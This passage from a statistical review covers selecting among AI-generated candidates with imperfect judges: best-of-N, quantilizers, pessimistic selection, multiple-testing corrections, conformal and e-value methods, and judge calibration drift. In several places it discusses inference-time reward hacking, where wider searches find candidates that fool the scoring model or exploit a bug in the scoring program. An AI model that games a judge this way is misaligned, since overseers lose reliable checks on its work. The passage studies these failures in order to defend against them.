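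If the flawed candidates are worth zero and the others behave as in the first table, the average true value of the winner is 1.6 with 100 candidates, 0.8 with 1,000 and almost exactly zero with 10,000. If the flaw does harm, the average can go far below zero.

### What the top scores determine

When candidates are either good or bad, an ROC curve describes how well a judge's scores separate them on a given task. If the judge approves every candidate that scores above a threshold, it has a true-positive rate τ and a false-positive rate f at that threshold. The curve plots τ against f for every possible threshold. At a very high threshold, the judge approves almost nothing, so the point is near the origin. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right, until the judge approves everything and both rates are 100%.

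Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, use this curve to compare best-of-N with resampling until a candidate scores above a threshold, which they call rejection sampling. For any given threshold, rejection sampling has the precision from Bayes' rule. Raising the threshold shrinks both τ and f, and their ratio approaches the slope of the curve at the origin. If that slope is m, the chance of submitting a good candidate approaches

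mp / (mp + 1 − p)

Best-of-N provably approaches the same limit as N grows. With the coding agent's base rate of 5%, the limit is 68% for a slope of 40 and 17% for a slope of 4. The limit is 100% if some good candidates outscore every bad one.

Suppose good candidates are worth 1, bad ones are worth 0, and the judge adds independent noise. The slope at the origin then depends on the tails of the noise. With normal noise the slope is infinite, and a wide enough search almost always picks a good candidate. With the heavy-tailed noise from the previous example the slope is 1, so the chance of picking a good candidate approaches the base rate as the search widens.

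Iyengar derives an equivalent result for judges that give a finite set of scores. The chance of submitting a good candidate is a weighted average of the share of candidates at each score that are good. Each score's weight is the chance that it is the highest among N candidates. This chance is R^N − Q^N, where R is the share of candidates with that score or lower and Q is the share with a lower score. As N grows, the weight on the highest possible score approaches 1.

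For example, suppose a language model gives 10 out of 10 to 0.1% of candidates, and only 10% of those are good. It gives 9 to another 5%, of which 60% are good. The rest score 8 or less, and 2% of them are good. Overall, 4.9% of candidates are good. Best-of-N submits a good candidate 25% of the time with ten candidates and 55% with 100. This falls to 28% with 1,000 and 10% with 10,000, because a larger search is more likely to find a 10.

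The ROC curve for this judge has a slope of about 2 near the origin and about 29 just beyond that region. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N never gets worse with more candidates if the curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper as it moves away from the origin. So when candidates are either good or bad, best-of-N can get worse on a single task only if some higher-scoring candidates are less likely to be good than some lower-scoring ones.

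### Why small searches do not predict large ones

With two candidates, the success rate depends only on the base rate and the area under the whole ROC curve, which is the chance that a random good candidate outscores a random bad one. With very many candidates, it depends only on the corner of the curve near the origin. The area under the curve is a poor guide to the shape of that corner. If all the candidates with a score of 10 in the example above were good, instead of a tenth of them, the success rate would rise from 25% to 26% with ten candidates, but from 10% to nearly 100% with 10,000.

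Dorner and colleagues prove this for any judge whose best-of-N success rate has a limit below 100%. For any number of candidates n, there is another judge with almost the same success rates for every search up to n, but whose success rate approaches 0% as the search grows further. There is also one that matches just as closely up to n and then approaches 100%. If the curve is known to be concave, the decline is ruled out, but the success rate could still approach 100%.

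If the success rate could change direction only once as the number of candidates, N, grows, a system could stop at the first decline. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem to this effect in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They claim that for any bounded measure of true quality, the average quality under best-of-N either moves in one direction as N grows or has a single peak or trough. This claim is too general. Suppose that, in order of score, the bottom 90% of candidates are bad, the next 9% are good, the next 0.99% are bad and the top 0.01% are good. Best-of-N then succeeds 9% of the time with one candidate, 70% with 20, 6% with 500 and 99% with 50,000. The claim does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, which may be common in practice, but to rely on it, a user would have to know in advance that this is true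 of the judge.

*ROC-n-reroll* used models from the Qwen3 and Llama families both to answer math questions and to score the answers from 0 to 10. Dorner and colleagues collected 1,000 answers to each of a few questions, estimated the ROC curves, and found that their formulas closely matched simulated searches. They used the same answers for the estimates and the simulations, so the comparison checks the formulas more than it tests prediction. On one grade-school question, the judges gave almost identical results with up to three candidates but diverged with more.

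They also ran both methods on every test question in two math benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH500, using Qwen3-1.7B to generate the answers. On GSM8K, a judge with 4 billion parameters and one with 32 billion performed equally well in small searches but differently in larger ones. Rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-N for the same average number of candidates, but this advantage disappeared as the searches grew. This agrees with the theory, which guarantees the advantage for concave curves.

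Iyengar's results suggest that estimating the curve from comparisons across different issues can overstate the judge's skill. When a language model scored patches for real software issues, good patches outscored bad ones 79% of the time when the comparison mixed patches from different issues, but 75% of the time within one issue. Part of the judge's apparent skill came from giving higher scores on easier issues, which does not help it choose between patches for the same issue. Iyengar also found that the score formula forecast large searches no better than a fitted power law.

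### Declines in practice

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) gave an early report that searching more candidates can lower accuracy. They trained a model to score solutions to grade-school math problems and submitted the highest-scoring one. Accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions per problem, then started to fall. They suggested that the larger searches were finding solutions that fooled the scoring model, and they used 100 solutions per problem in most of their tests.

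Gao and colleagues measured the effect systematically in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true standard. The judges were smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on its preferences. As the number of candidates N grew, the true score of the selected candidate first rose and then fell. It followed the formula d(α − βd), where d is √(ln N − (N − 1)/N) and the constants α and β depend on the judge. They chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it still fit when they tested it on searches of up to 60,000. This is consistent with the result of Dorner and colleagues, which shows only that such extrapolation can't work for every judge.

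Larger judges and more training data raised the true score that best-of-N could reach. A larger generator started from better answers and gained less from the search, but its true score peaked at almost the same N. Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal noise can't produce a peak, so the judges' errors must have had heavy tails or depended on the answers.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in open reward models and mostly didn't find them. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also ran an automated search for the highest-scoring text. The best string it found scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, and Llama would almost never have written it. A better search might have found more extreme scores, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.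 They concluded that the declines seen by Gao and colleagues probably came from errors that depend on quality.

Later experiments found a decline only in some cases. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, had a small model, Phi-3-Mini, answer GSM8K problems and used each of four reward models to choose the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers. With the smallest judge, accuracy was 5.6% lower than with no selection. With the other three, it was 4% to 13% higher. On harder math problems, accuracy with the smallest judge was about 3% higher than with no selection, but the margin of error was larger than that. Khalaf and colleagues used much smaller judges, with 44 million parameters, and saw declines in some training runs. All these judges are small by current standards, so the values of N at which they failed may not apply to stronger ones.

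Aouad and colleagues studied how far a search can usefully go when the judge learned from M comparisons between pairs of answers. In their model, the gain over a random answer grows no faster than √(ln N), where N is the number of candidates, and stops growing by the time N is roughly as large as M. This limit holds for any method of learning from the comparisons. Doubling the maximum gain would require increasing the number of comparisons from M to about M⁴. They tested the predicted dependence on M with judges of up to 4 billion parameters trained on up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. This fit is more persuasive than the derivation, which makes the strong simplifying assumption that the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution.

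### What a smaller search guarantees

Limiting N gives some protection no matter how bad the judge is. Suppose each candidate has probability ε of being dangerous. Best-of-N can submit a dangerous candidate only if at least one of the N is dangerous, and the chance of that is at most Nε. If one candidate in 1,000 is dangerous, a search of ten submits a dangerous one at most 1% of the time, even if the judge always scores dangerous candidates highest. The bound holds even when the candidates aren't independent, as long as ε applies to every candidate. A search that learns from earlier scores can break this condition, as a later section explains.

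The same limit applies to good properties. If only one candidate in 1,000 is good, a search of ten candidates finds a good one at most 1% of the time. Keeping N small is therefore a useful precaution only when good candidates are much more common than dangerous ones.

Resampling until the judge approves a candidate has a similar limit. If the judge approves a share s of candidates, the submitted candidate is at most 1/s times as likely as a random one to have any given property. The judge approves 5.9% of the coding agent's patches, so the limit is about 17 times, even with unlimited attempts.

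A *quantilizer* ranks the candidates by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, so no property becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in a random candidate. With a pool of 10,000 and q = 1%, it picks from the top 100, and the limit is 100 times. Best-of-N on the same pool could make a property 10,000 times as likely.

The quantilizer loses some of the benefit of an accurate judge. In the first table's example, a random pick from the top 1% of a large pool is worth 1.9 on average, compared with 2.7 for the best of 10,000. The best of 100 has the same cap of 100 and is worth 1.8, so the quantilizer gets slightly more value for the same protection but needs many more candidates. With 3,200 solutions to a problem, Cobbe and colleagues got the best results from a related approach, letting roughly the top 30 vote on the final answer.

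These caps are of little use without some idea of ε. A dangerous property that affects 1% of candidates can still appear in every submission under a cap of 100. If the property is very rare, measuring ε takes a very large sample.

### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the size of the judge's errors. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the scores over ordinary candidates. Best-of-N returns any given candidate at most N times as often as a single draw would, so the winner's mean squared error is at most Ne², and its root-mean-square error is at most e√N. Suppose quality and scores both run from 0 to 1, and one candidate in 1,000 is worth 0 but scores 1, above all the others, which are scored correctly. Then e is about 0.03, and the bound reaches 1, the largest possible error, at N = 1,000.

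The loss from best-of-N, compared with a given better way of answering, is at most the sum of two terms. The first falls roughly as 1/N, because a wider search is more likely to contain a good answer. The second is e√N, where e is the judge's error, and on some specially constructed tasks the loss does grow at that rate, up to logarithmic factors. With the best choice of N, the bound on the loss shrinks as e^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to e. For e = 0.01, that is 0.046 compared with 0.01, leaving out constants that depend on the task.

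Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, sets the amount of trust in the judge separately from the number of candidates. It ignores candidates that score below a cutoff and picks among the rest with probability proportional to how far each scores above it. A setting called β determines the cutoff. It also limits how much more likely any candidate can become, to a factor of roughly the range of the scores divided by β. The method therefore resembles a quantilizer that favors higher scores within the top group. With the right β, its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, and drawing more candidates never pushes its performance below a guaranteed level.

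The right β depends on the judge's error and on how often the generator produces good answers, and the user may know neither. The method also needs somewhat more candidates, in proportion to 1/e instead of 1/e^(2/3). It helps mostly when the judge is bad. In the experiment with 8,192 answers, it turned the 5.6% loss from the weakest judge into a gain of 0.9%, about the size of its margin of error. With the two strongest judges on the same problems, it did no better than best-of-N. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant.

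Khalaf and colleagues study two other ways to limit optimization against the judge's score. Soft best-of-N picks a candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 the pick is random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates and picks the highest-scoring one, with a single setting controlling how strongly it optimizes. To choose λ or N, they use HedgeTune, an algorithm that estimates the point where stronger optimization stops improving true quality. In a simulation where the judge was wrong only about its top 5% of answers, the best λ gave about 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-N when there were around 50 or more candidates.

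HedgeTune needs true scores for a sample of candidates, so it depends on a more expensive judge being right. The sample must also include the errors that matter at the chosen N. If one candidate in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the original judge score it above all unflawed candidates, a sample of 1,000 will miss the flaw 37% of the time, and a search over 1,000 candidates will submit a flawed one 63% of the time.

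## Which multiple-testing corrections carry over to an approval filter?

A system that keeps every promising candidate can raise the score needed for approval as its search widens. Corrections for multiple comparisons determine how far to raise it. They work on p-values, but a judge produces scores or verdicts, so the user first has to find out what scores the judge gives bad candidates.

### Turning scores into p-values

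The standard calibration from the first section ranks a new candidate among m known-bad ones and gives it a p-value of (k + 1)/(m + 1), where k is the number of known-bad candidates that score at least as high. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this formula as a test for outliers, which are new data points from a different distribution than a clean reference dataset. Here the known-bad patches are the reference data, and a good patch is an outlier.

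If a new patch is bad and exchangeable with the m known-bad patches, it is equally likely to have any of the m + 1 ranks, so it ranks first with probability 1/(m + 1). That is also the smallest p-value the method can produce, however good the candidate is. With 99 known-bad patches, no p-value can be below 1%.

For exchangeability to hold, the known-bad patches should come from the same generator and mix of tasks as the new ones, and nobody should have used them to train or tune the judge. A collection of mistakes that reviewers caught would not qualify, because it leaves out the ones they missed.

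Even then, as Bates and colleagues point out, the p-values are valid only on average over possible calibration sets. A user with an unlucky set gets p-values that are too small every time they use it. If the system approves only patches that outscore all m known-bad ones, the false-positive rate averages 1/(m + 1), but for about one calibration set in twenty it is more than three times that. Bates and colleagues also construct larger p-values that are valid for all but a chosen fraction of calibration sets, though a filter that uses them finds fewer good candidates.

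### Bonferroni and Holm

Suppose an agent writes ten patches and the user has 999 known-bad ones. The table shows the six smallest p-values and the limits that three corrections set for them at α = 5%. The other four p-values are above 0.1.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
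| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

Without a correction, all six patches pass. Bonferroni's method compares every p-value with α/N, here 0.005, and approves two. Each bad patch then has at most a 0.5% chance of passing, so the chance that any bad patch among the ten passes is at most 5%. This bound comes from adding up probabilities, so it holds however the patches depend on one another.

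Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with α/N, the next smallest with α/(N − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. It approves three patches and gives the same guarantee. Suppose N₀ of the patches are bad. When the method reaches the first bad one, it has approved at most N − N₀ others, so the limit is no higher than α/N₀. The chance that any of the N₀ bad patches has a p-value that small is at most α.

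The improvement over Bonferroni is tiny when few candidates pass. With 1,000 candidates and eight approvals, Holm's limit has risen by less than 1%.

To illustrate the drawbacks of these methods in a wide search, suppose bad patches have standard normal scores and good patches have normal scores with a mean of 2.9 and the same standard deviation. Approving every patch scoring above 2.05 would give the coding agent's usual rates, τ = 80% and f = 2%. The next table shows what Bonferroni requires instead.

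| N | Score needed | Known-bad examples needed | Good patches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 19 | 90% |
| 100 | 3.29 | 1,999 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 4.42 | 199,999 | 6.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.33 | 19,999,999 | 0.8% |

The required score rises slowly with N, but the number of known-bad examples required grows in proportion to N. Each example needs a label from a standard stricter than the judge, so getting enough labels is often the main obstacle in wide searches.

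Holm's method is practical in smaller searches. *ProxyGuard* (Mahato and Dhungana, 2026) covers the case where researchers cannot share a private dataset and instead release a substitute, such as synthetic data. A substitute is valid if models trained on it meet preset requirements when tested on real target data. The paper reports 5,000 simulated searches, each over 20 candidates with three requirements per candidate. Accepting any candidate whose measured averages met the limits led to an invalid approval in every search. Testing each candidate separately at the 5% level did so in 44.0% of searches, and Holm's method did so in 1.94%.

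Twenty independent tests that each erred exactly 5% of the time would have produced at least one error in 64% of searches. The lower figures are probably due to the tests being conservative and all candidates sharing the same target data. A candidate's overall p-value was the largest of the p-values for its three requirements, so a strong result on one requirement could not make up for a weak result on another.

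Mahato and Dhungana also test whether the generator is reliable, which does not require identifying the good candidates. They count the candidates that score well and subtract an allowance for bad ones that scored well by luck. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, 95% of them valid, this method confirmed that the generator was more than 80% reliable in 64.2% of trials, compared with 5.6% when counting only candidates that passed Holm's test. With stronger evidence about each candidate, the Holm version did better.

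### Benjamini–Hochberg

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/N, and approves the k candidates with the smallest p-values. In the ten-patch example, k is 5. The fourth patch's p-value is above its own limit (0.021 against 0.020), but the procedure still approves the patch because the fifth p-value is within its limit.

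The limit rises with k because the number of false approvals allowed grows with the total number of approvals. If 100 of 10,000 candidates pass, the limit is 0.0005, and about 2,000 known-bad examples are enough, compared with 200,000 for Bonferroni.

With the score distributions above, 1,000 patches and 50 good ones, the methods compare as follows.

| Method at α = 5% | Score needed | Good patches approved | Bad patches approved | False-approval share |
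|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.64 | 45 | 47.5 | 51% |
| Bonferroni | 3.89 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 3.05 | 22 | 1.1 | 5% |

These are averages, and the last column is the average number of bad approvals divided by the average number of approvals. Benjamini–Hochberg fails to approve 28 of the 50 good patches, and Bonferroni fails to approve 42. At α = 10%, Benjamini–Hochberg would approve about 28 good patches and 3 bad ones.

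Once the search is large, the score that Benjamini–Hochberg requires depends on the base rate but hardly on N. With 10,000 patches and the same 5% base rate, it still requires a score of about 3.05 and approves 221 of the 500 good patches, while Bonferroni approves 32. If only 0.5% of patches were good, Benjamini–Hochberg would require 3.95 and approve 15% of the good ones. On a hopeless task, where every approval is false, it has to limit the chance of approving anything to 5%, as Bonferroni does.

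Neither Bonferroni nor Benjamini–Hochberg helps much when the judge returns only pass or fail. With f = 2%, every patch that passes the tests has a p-value of about 0.02. Bonferroni at 5% would approve a passing patch only when N is 1 or 2. Benjamini–Hochberg would approve the passing patches only if they made up at least 40% of all candidates. In the coding example 5.9% pass, so it approves none. It correctly detects that the false-approval share is too high, but it can't separate good patches from bad ones without finer scores.

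### Conformal selection

*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) adapts Benjamini–Hochberg to choosing from a large pool when a model predicts which items are good. The method, conformal selection, uses a labeled random sample of the pool, with both good and bad items. For a yes-or-no standard, one version of the p-value is a fraction. Its numerator is one plus the number of bad labeled items that score at least as high as the candidate, and its denominator is one plus the total number of labeled items.

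Ordinary confidence levels don't hold among the candidates a filter selects. In one experiment on molecules, 3% of which were active against HIV, a standard method gave each molecule a set of plausible labels that contained the true label 90% of the time. Among molecules whose set contained only "active", about 80% were inactive. Even at 99% confidence, more than 35% were inactive. The confidence level was correct across all molecules, but selecting the apparently active ones concentrated the errors, as Bayes' rule predicts for any rare property.

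Conformal selection kept the false discovery rate almost exactly at its target and found many more active molecules than Bonferroni. Jin and Candès had to limit that comparison to 1,000 molecules because Bonferroni on a larger set would have required p-values smaller than their labeled data could produce.

Dividing by all labeled items makes the p-values smaller, which helps when many candidates are good. But it also makes the guarantee depend on the base rate. Suppose half the labeled patches are bad, but the agent then works on harder bugs where 95% of patches are. Even if bad patches score exactly as before, a 5% target yields a false discovery rate of about 9.5% in a large search. Ranking against known-bad patches alone avoids this.

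Gui, Jin and Ren extended conformal selection to the outputs of large AI models in *Conformal Alignment* (2024). They call an output aligned if it meets a chosen standard, such as agreeing with a reference answer or an expert's report. They train a predictor of alignment on outputs of known quality and calibrate it on a separate labeled set. The method approves new outputs whose predicted quality exceeds a threshold set by Benjamini–Hochberg. They applied it to question answering and to reports on medical scans.

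### E-values and accumulating evidence

P-values are awkward when a system gathers evidence in stages and decides after each stage whether to continue. An *e-value* is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the candidate is bad. It is like the money a gambler holds after starting with $1 and betting that the candidate is good, at odds that would be fair if it were bad. A bad candidate's e-value reaches 1/α with probability at most α.

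E-values from successive tests can be multiplied if each averages at most 1 for a bad candidate, given everything seen before. Fresh data can satisfy this condition, but rerunning the same deterministic tests cannot, because the first result already determines the second.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, use this property in POPPER, a system that checks scientific hypotheses. One language-model agent designs an experiment from a description of the available datasets, without seeing the data. Another writes the code and obtains a p-value. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value using e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is between 0 and 1, and multiplies the e-values together. It accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α.

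One hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of the immune protein interleukin-2. The first experiment gave a p-value of 1, which reduced the product to 0.5. The second gave 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third produced no result, and the fourth gave 0.00047, bringing the product to 30.78, well above the 10 needed at α = 10%. (The arithmetic implies that the failed third experiment halved the product too.)

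Huang, Jin and colleagues tested the system on data shuffled to remove any real effects. With α = 10%, it accepted false hypotheses 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of the time on three sets of problems. It accepted 58–64% of the true ones. When it combined the p-values with Fisher's method, which assumes that the tests are independent and their number is fixed in advance, it accepted false hypotheses 17–31% of the time.

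The guarantee also depends on the agents' competence. It holds only if every experiment tests for an effect that is absent when the main hypothesis is false. POPPER uses a language model to screen out irrelevant experiments, and without this check the false acceptance rate rose to 34% on the interleukin-2 problems. The rate reached 78% when a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, ran the whole system, and no later correction to the p-values could have fixed these errors.

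POPPER limits the error rate for each hypothesis separately, not the false-approval share. If 95% of the hypotheses were false, about three-quarters of those it accepted would be false at a 10% error rate and 60% power.

The *e-BH* procedure extends e-values to many candidates. Given N candidates, it finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least N/(kα), and approves the k candidates with the largest e-values. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below α, even when the e-values are dependent. If the procedure approves R candidates, each has an e-value of at least N/(Rα). Each false approval adds 1/R to the share of approvals that are false, and 1/R is at most α/N times that candidate's e-value. Each bad candidate's e-value has an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most N bad candidates, so the expected share is at most α.

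This generality can reduce statistical power. In the ten-patch example, the best patch has a p-value of 0.001, which becomes an e-value of 16 with κ = 0.5. Approving it alone would require an e-value of 200, and approving five patches would require at least 40 for each. E-BH approves none of the patches that Benjamini–Hochberg accepted, for any choice of κ. E-values do better when a system can collect several rounds of fresh evidence on each candidate.

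*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested e-BH on agents that look for patterns in another model's behavior. One agent looked for dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and another for prompts that make an image generator favor cats of one color. Five existing search methods had false discovery rates between 40% and nearly 100%.

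The researchers then reserved half of each method's queries for testing the proposed patterns on fresh outputs and applied e-BH with a 10% target. The false discovery rate fell to about 10% on average, but stayed higher on some tasks. The methods also found 36% fewer true patterns for the same number of queries.

Part of the loss arises because e-BH needs an upper limit on N in advance, and a high limit raises the approval threshold for every candidate. Using the number actually tested instead can invalidate the guarantee. For example, a search might stop early whenever a bad candidate gets a high e-value by luck, making N smallest when a false approval is most likely.

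DISCO, a new method from Madras and colleagues, lets N depend on the search but restricts the information the search receives. In the main version, the component that chooses the next hypothesis receives only a coarse category for each e-value. That version also stops testing a hypothesis after a fixed number of rounds or once its e-value is high enough. DISCO found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same 10% target. A pattern counted as true if it held up in 100 further queries using the same kind of prompts, so this check would have missed any error built into that setup.

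### A stream of proposals

A research agent may keep proposing ideas indefinitely and need an answer on each before the next arrives. Online methods handle this by giving the system an error budget to spend over time. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, uses one called LORD. The limit for proposal t is

α_t = γ_t W₀ + (α − W₀) × (sum of γ_(t−τ) over past approvals at times τ)

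Here W₀ is the initial budget, and the weights γ₁, γ₂, … add up to at most 1 and shrink over time. Each approval therefore adds to the budget and raises the limit most for the next proposal.

In Sargsyan's example, α is 5% and W₀ is 0.5%. The first proposal passes because its p-value of 0.00009 is below the limit of 0.00027. This approval raises the limit for the second proposal to 0.0025, but that proposal fails because its p-value is 0.048. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, LORD kept the false discovery rate near 1%, while testing each hypothesis at 5% gave a rate of 41%.

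These limits are hard to meet with p-values computed from known-bad examples. Meeting the first limit would take about 3,700 examples. With the same settings, the limit after 1,000 proposals without an approval would be about 0.0000002, and meeting it would take about five million examples.

LORD also requires each bad proposal's p-value to be independent of the earlier decisions. Ranking every proposal against the same known-bad examples would violate this condition. Sargsyan meets it by giving every hypothesis its own portion of the validation data, so each gets only a small share. A later section covers ways to reuse the data.

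An online version of e-BH does not need the independence condition. It assigns proposal t a weight γ_t in advance and approves k proposals if each has an e-value of at least 1/(kαγ_t). The proof is the same as before, with γ_t in place of 1/N. As k grows, the system may approve proposals it had earlier declined. The weights still have to shrink in an endless stream, so a late proposal needs strong evidence unless the system has already approved many others.

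### Calibrating when to trust the judge

Another approach limits the error rate among the verdicts that the system chooses to trust, without using N. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies it to language models that pick the better of two answers. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the system accepts the verdict only if the average of the two results is far enough from an even split.

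SCOPE sets the cutoff using comparisons that humans have already labeled. With a 10% error target, each correct judgment that a cutoff would accept adds 0.1 points and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. SCOPE uses the most lenient cutoff with a total of at least one point. For example, a cutoff that accepts 100 labeled judgments can include at most nine errors. The one-point minimum covers the most that one new judgment could subtract.

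Across three benchmarks and four judges, 9.7–9.9% of accepted judgments were wrong, compared with 12–27% when the judges answered everything. The share of judgments accepted ranged from 25% for a small judge on one benchmark to 98% for a larger judge on another.

In some versions of this approach, searching for the best cutoff is itself a multiple-comparisons problem. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge that is unsure of a factual answer can search the web and try again, so the system has two cutoffs to set. The researchers compute an upper confidence limit on the error rate for every pair of cutoffs. Among the pairs whose limit is below the target, they use the one that accepts the most verdicts. Each limit is valid for a pair chosen in advance, but not necessarily for one selected this way, so they also report a version with a Bonferroni correction.

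The correction is practical here because it requires few additional labels. If a pair accepts 29 labeled verdicts and all are correct, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 10%. If the pair was chosen from a million, the same conclusion requires 160 verdicts, all correct.

Limiting the share of verdicts that are wrong can still leave a large share of approvals false. In the coding example, the tests wrongly pass 19 patches and wrongly reject 10, so only 2.9% of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong, but 32% of the approvals are. To limit the share of approvals that are false, the calibration has to count only approvals.

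The guarantee can also fail when a system resamples until approval. In the earlier example with 80 easy tasks and 20 hopeless ones, calibrating on first attempts would certify an error rate of 2.9% for a system whose submissions are wrong 19% of the time.

### When the known-bad examples are unrepresentative

Corrections for wide searches rely on the far tail of the bad candidates' scores, where small differences between old and new candidates matter most. Suppose the new bad patches score half a standard deviation higher than the known-bad ones, and the user applies Bonferroni at 5%. If all the new patches are bad, the chance of at least one false approval is 13% for a single patch, 23% for 100, 36% for 10,000 and 50% for a million.

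Changing the generator can cause much larger shifts. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three language models judge patches from 35 coding agents on the same 250 software issues. GPT-6 Sol approved between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed patches, depending on the agent. The range was 7.5% to 95% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 9.5% to 90% for GPT-5 mini.

Failed patches from more capable agents were more likely to pass, even when compared only with other failed patches for the same issue. The average rank correlation between agents' success rates and how often their failed patches passed was 0.82. It was 0.94 in a follow-up with eight configurations of a different coding system. Iyengar found the same pattern with test suites as judges.

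Li counted a patch as failed if it failed the benchmark's tests, which sometimes reject correct work. Stronger agents' failed patches may include more correct ones, which could explain part of the trend. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Li found a similar trend for web agents whose work human experts had labeled, though that comparison covered only four agents.

Reusing an old calibration can be worse than using none. When Li compared successive versions of the same agents, the error in the judged difference in success rate averaged 3.8 percentage points with the raw verdicts. It averaged 19.5 points after a standard correction based on the judge's error rates for the older version. The correction divides by τ − f, which magnifies any change in those rates between versions. With GPT-6 Sol's median rates, τ − f is about 0.38, so dividing by it multiplies the change by about 2.6.

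The simplest remedy is to collect new known-bad examples whenever the generator changes. If the types of candidate have changed in a known way, the user can instead give more weight to the old examples that resemble the new candidates. *ConfHit* (2026), which applies these p-values to AI-designed molecules, cites versions of the method that do this. Reweighting can't help with a type of mistake that the old examples don't contain.

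### Dependence between candidates

Ranking all candidates against the same known-bad examples makes their p-values depend on one another, because an unusually low-scoring set makes every candidate look good. Bates and colleagues prove that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the average false discovery rate despite this dependence, provided the candidates themselves are independent. Fisher's method, used to test whether all the candidates are bad, can give too many false alarms. With three times as many candidates as known-bad examples, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%.

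Candidates from one agent are often near copies of each other, so their test results are often dependent. Bonferroni, Holm and e-BH remain valid under any dependence. Benjamini–Hochberg has a version that does too, but it divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is about 9.8 for 10,000 candidates.

A valid guarantee on the average error rate may not protect individual searches. If one bad patch appears in 100 copies, a false discovery rate of 5% could mean that all approvals are false in 5% of searches and none are false in the rest. A similar problem arises if the judge overrates almost any patch for certain bugs. Calibrating on a mix of many bugs makes the error rate correct on average across bugs, but searches on those bugs may still go wrong nearly every time.

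### Systematic error

A correction can account for a judge's systematic errors only if the known-bad examples include them, and even then it may have to reject almost everything. Suppose one in 1,000 bad patches exploits a bug in the scoring program and outscores every other patch. In a search of 10,000 patches, a calibration set of known-bad patches large enough for Bonferroni contains about 200 that exploit the bug. A good patch scores below all of them, so its p-value can't be much below 0.001. Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.000005 or less, so every good patch is rejected.

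Benjamini–Hochberg fails as well. The roughly 232 patches it would otherwise approve now have p-values of up to 0.0022, and the procedure accepts p-values that high only if it approves more than 400 patches. The error guarantee still holds, but the filter is now useless for finding good work.

If the flaw is rarer, the calibration set may not include it. When one bad patch in 10,000 has the flaw, a set of 2,000 known-bad patches contains no example 82% of the time. Every flawed patch in the search then gets the smallest possible p-value. One such patch among 100 approvals barely changes the false-approval share, but it does much more harm if the system submits only its highest-scoring patch. The standard used to label the examples can also miss the same flaw as the judge, in which case the flawed patches are labeled good and never enter the known-bad set.

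## How reliable is the chosen candidate, and what does it cost to find out?

When a candidate is chosen for having the highest score, that score is too high on average. This is called the optimizer's curse, and the usual margin of error does not allow for it.

Suppose an agent trains ten models and tests each on its own random sample of 500 questions, so each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The highest score is 76%, the second highest is 75%, and the average of all ten is 71%. The ordinary 95% confidence interval for the top-scoring model extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of its score, from 72.1% to 79.9%.

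A 95% confidence interval contains a model's true accuracy 95% of the time if the model was picked before the test. In half of the misses, or 2.5% of tests, the model scores so well by luck that the whole interval lies above its true accuracy. Picking the top scorer favors these lucky results. If ten models are equally good, the winner's interval contains its true accuracy only if none of the ten got such a lucky score, which has a probability of 0.975^10, or 78%. With 100 equally good models, the probability falls to 8%.

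In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated choosing a winner from several candidates and computing a 90% interval for its true value. When the candidates did not differ, the interval contained the true value in 0.85% of datasets. When one candidate was clearly better than the rest, the interval contained it in 88.8%, because the same candidate won almost every time and luck had little effect on the choice.

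### Intervals for a winner

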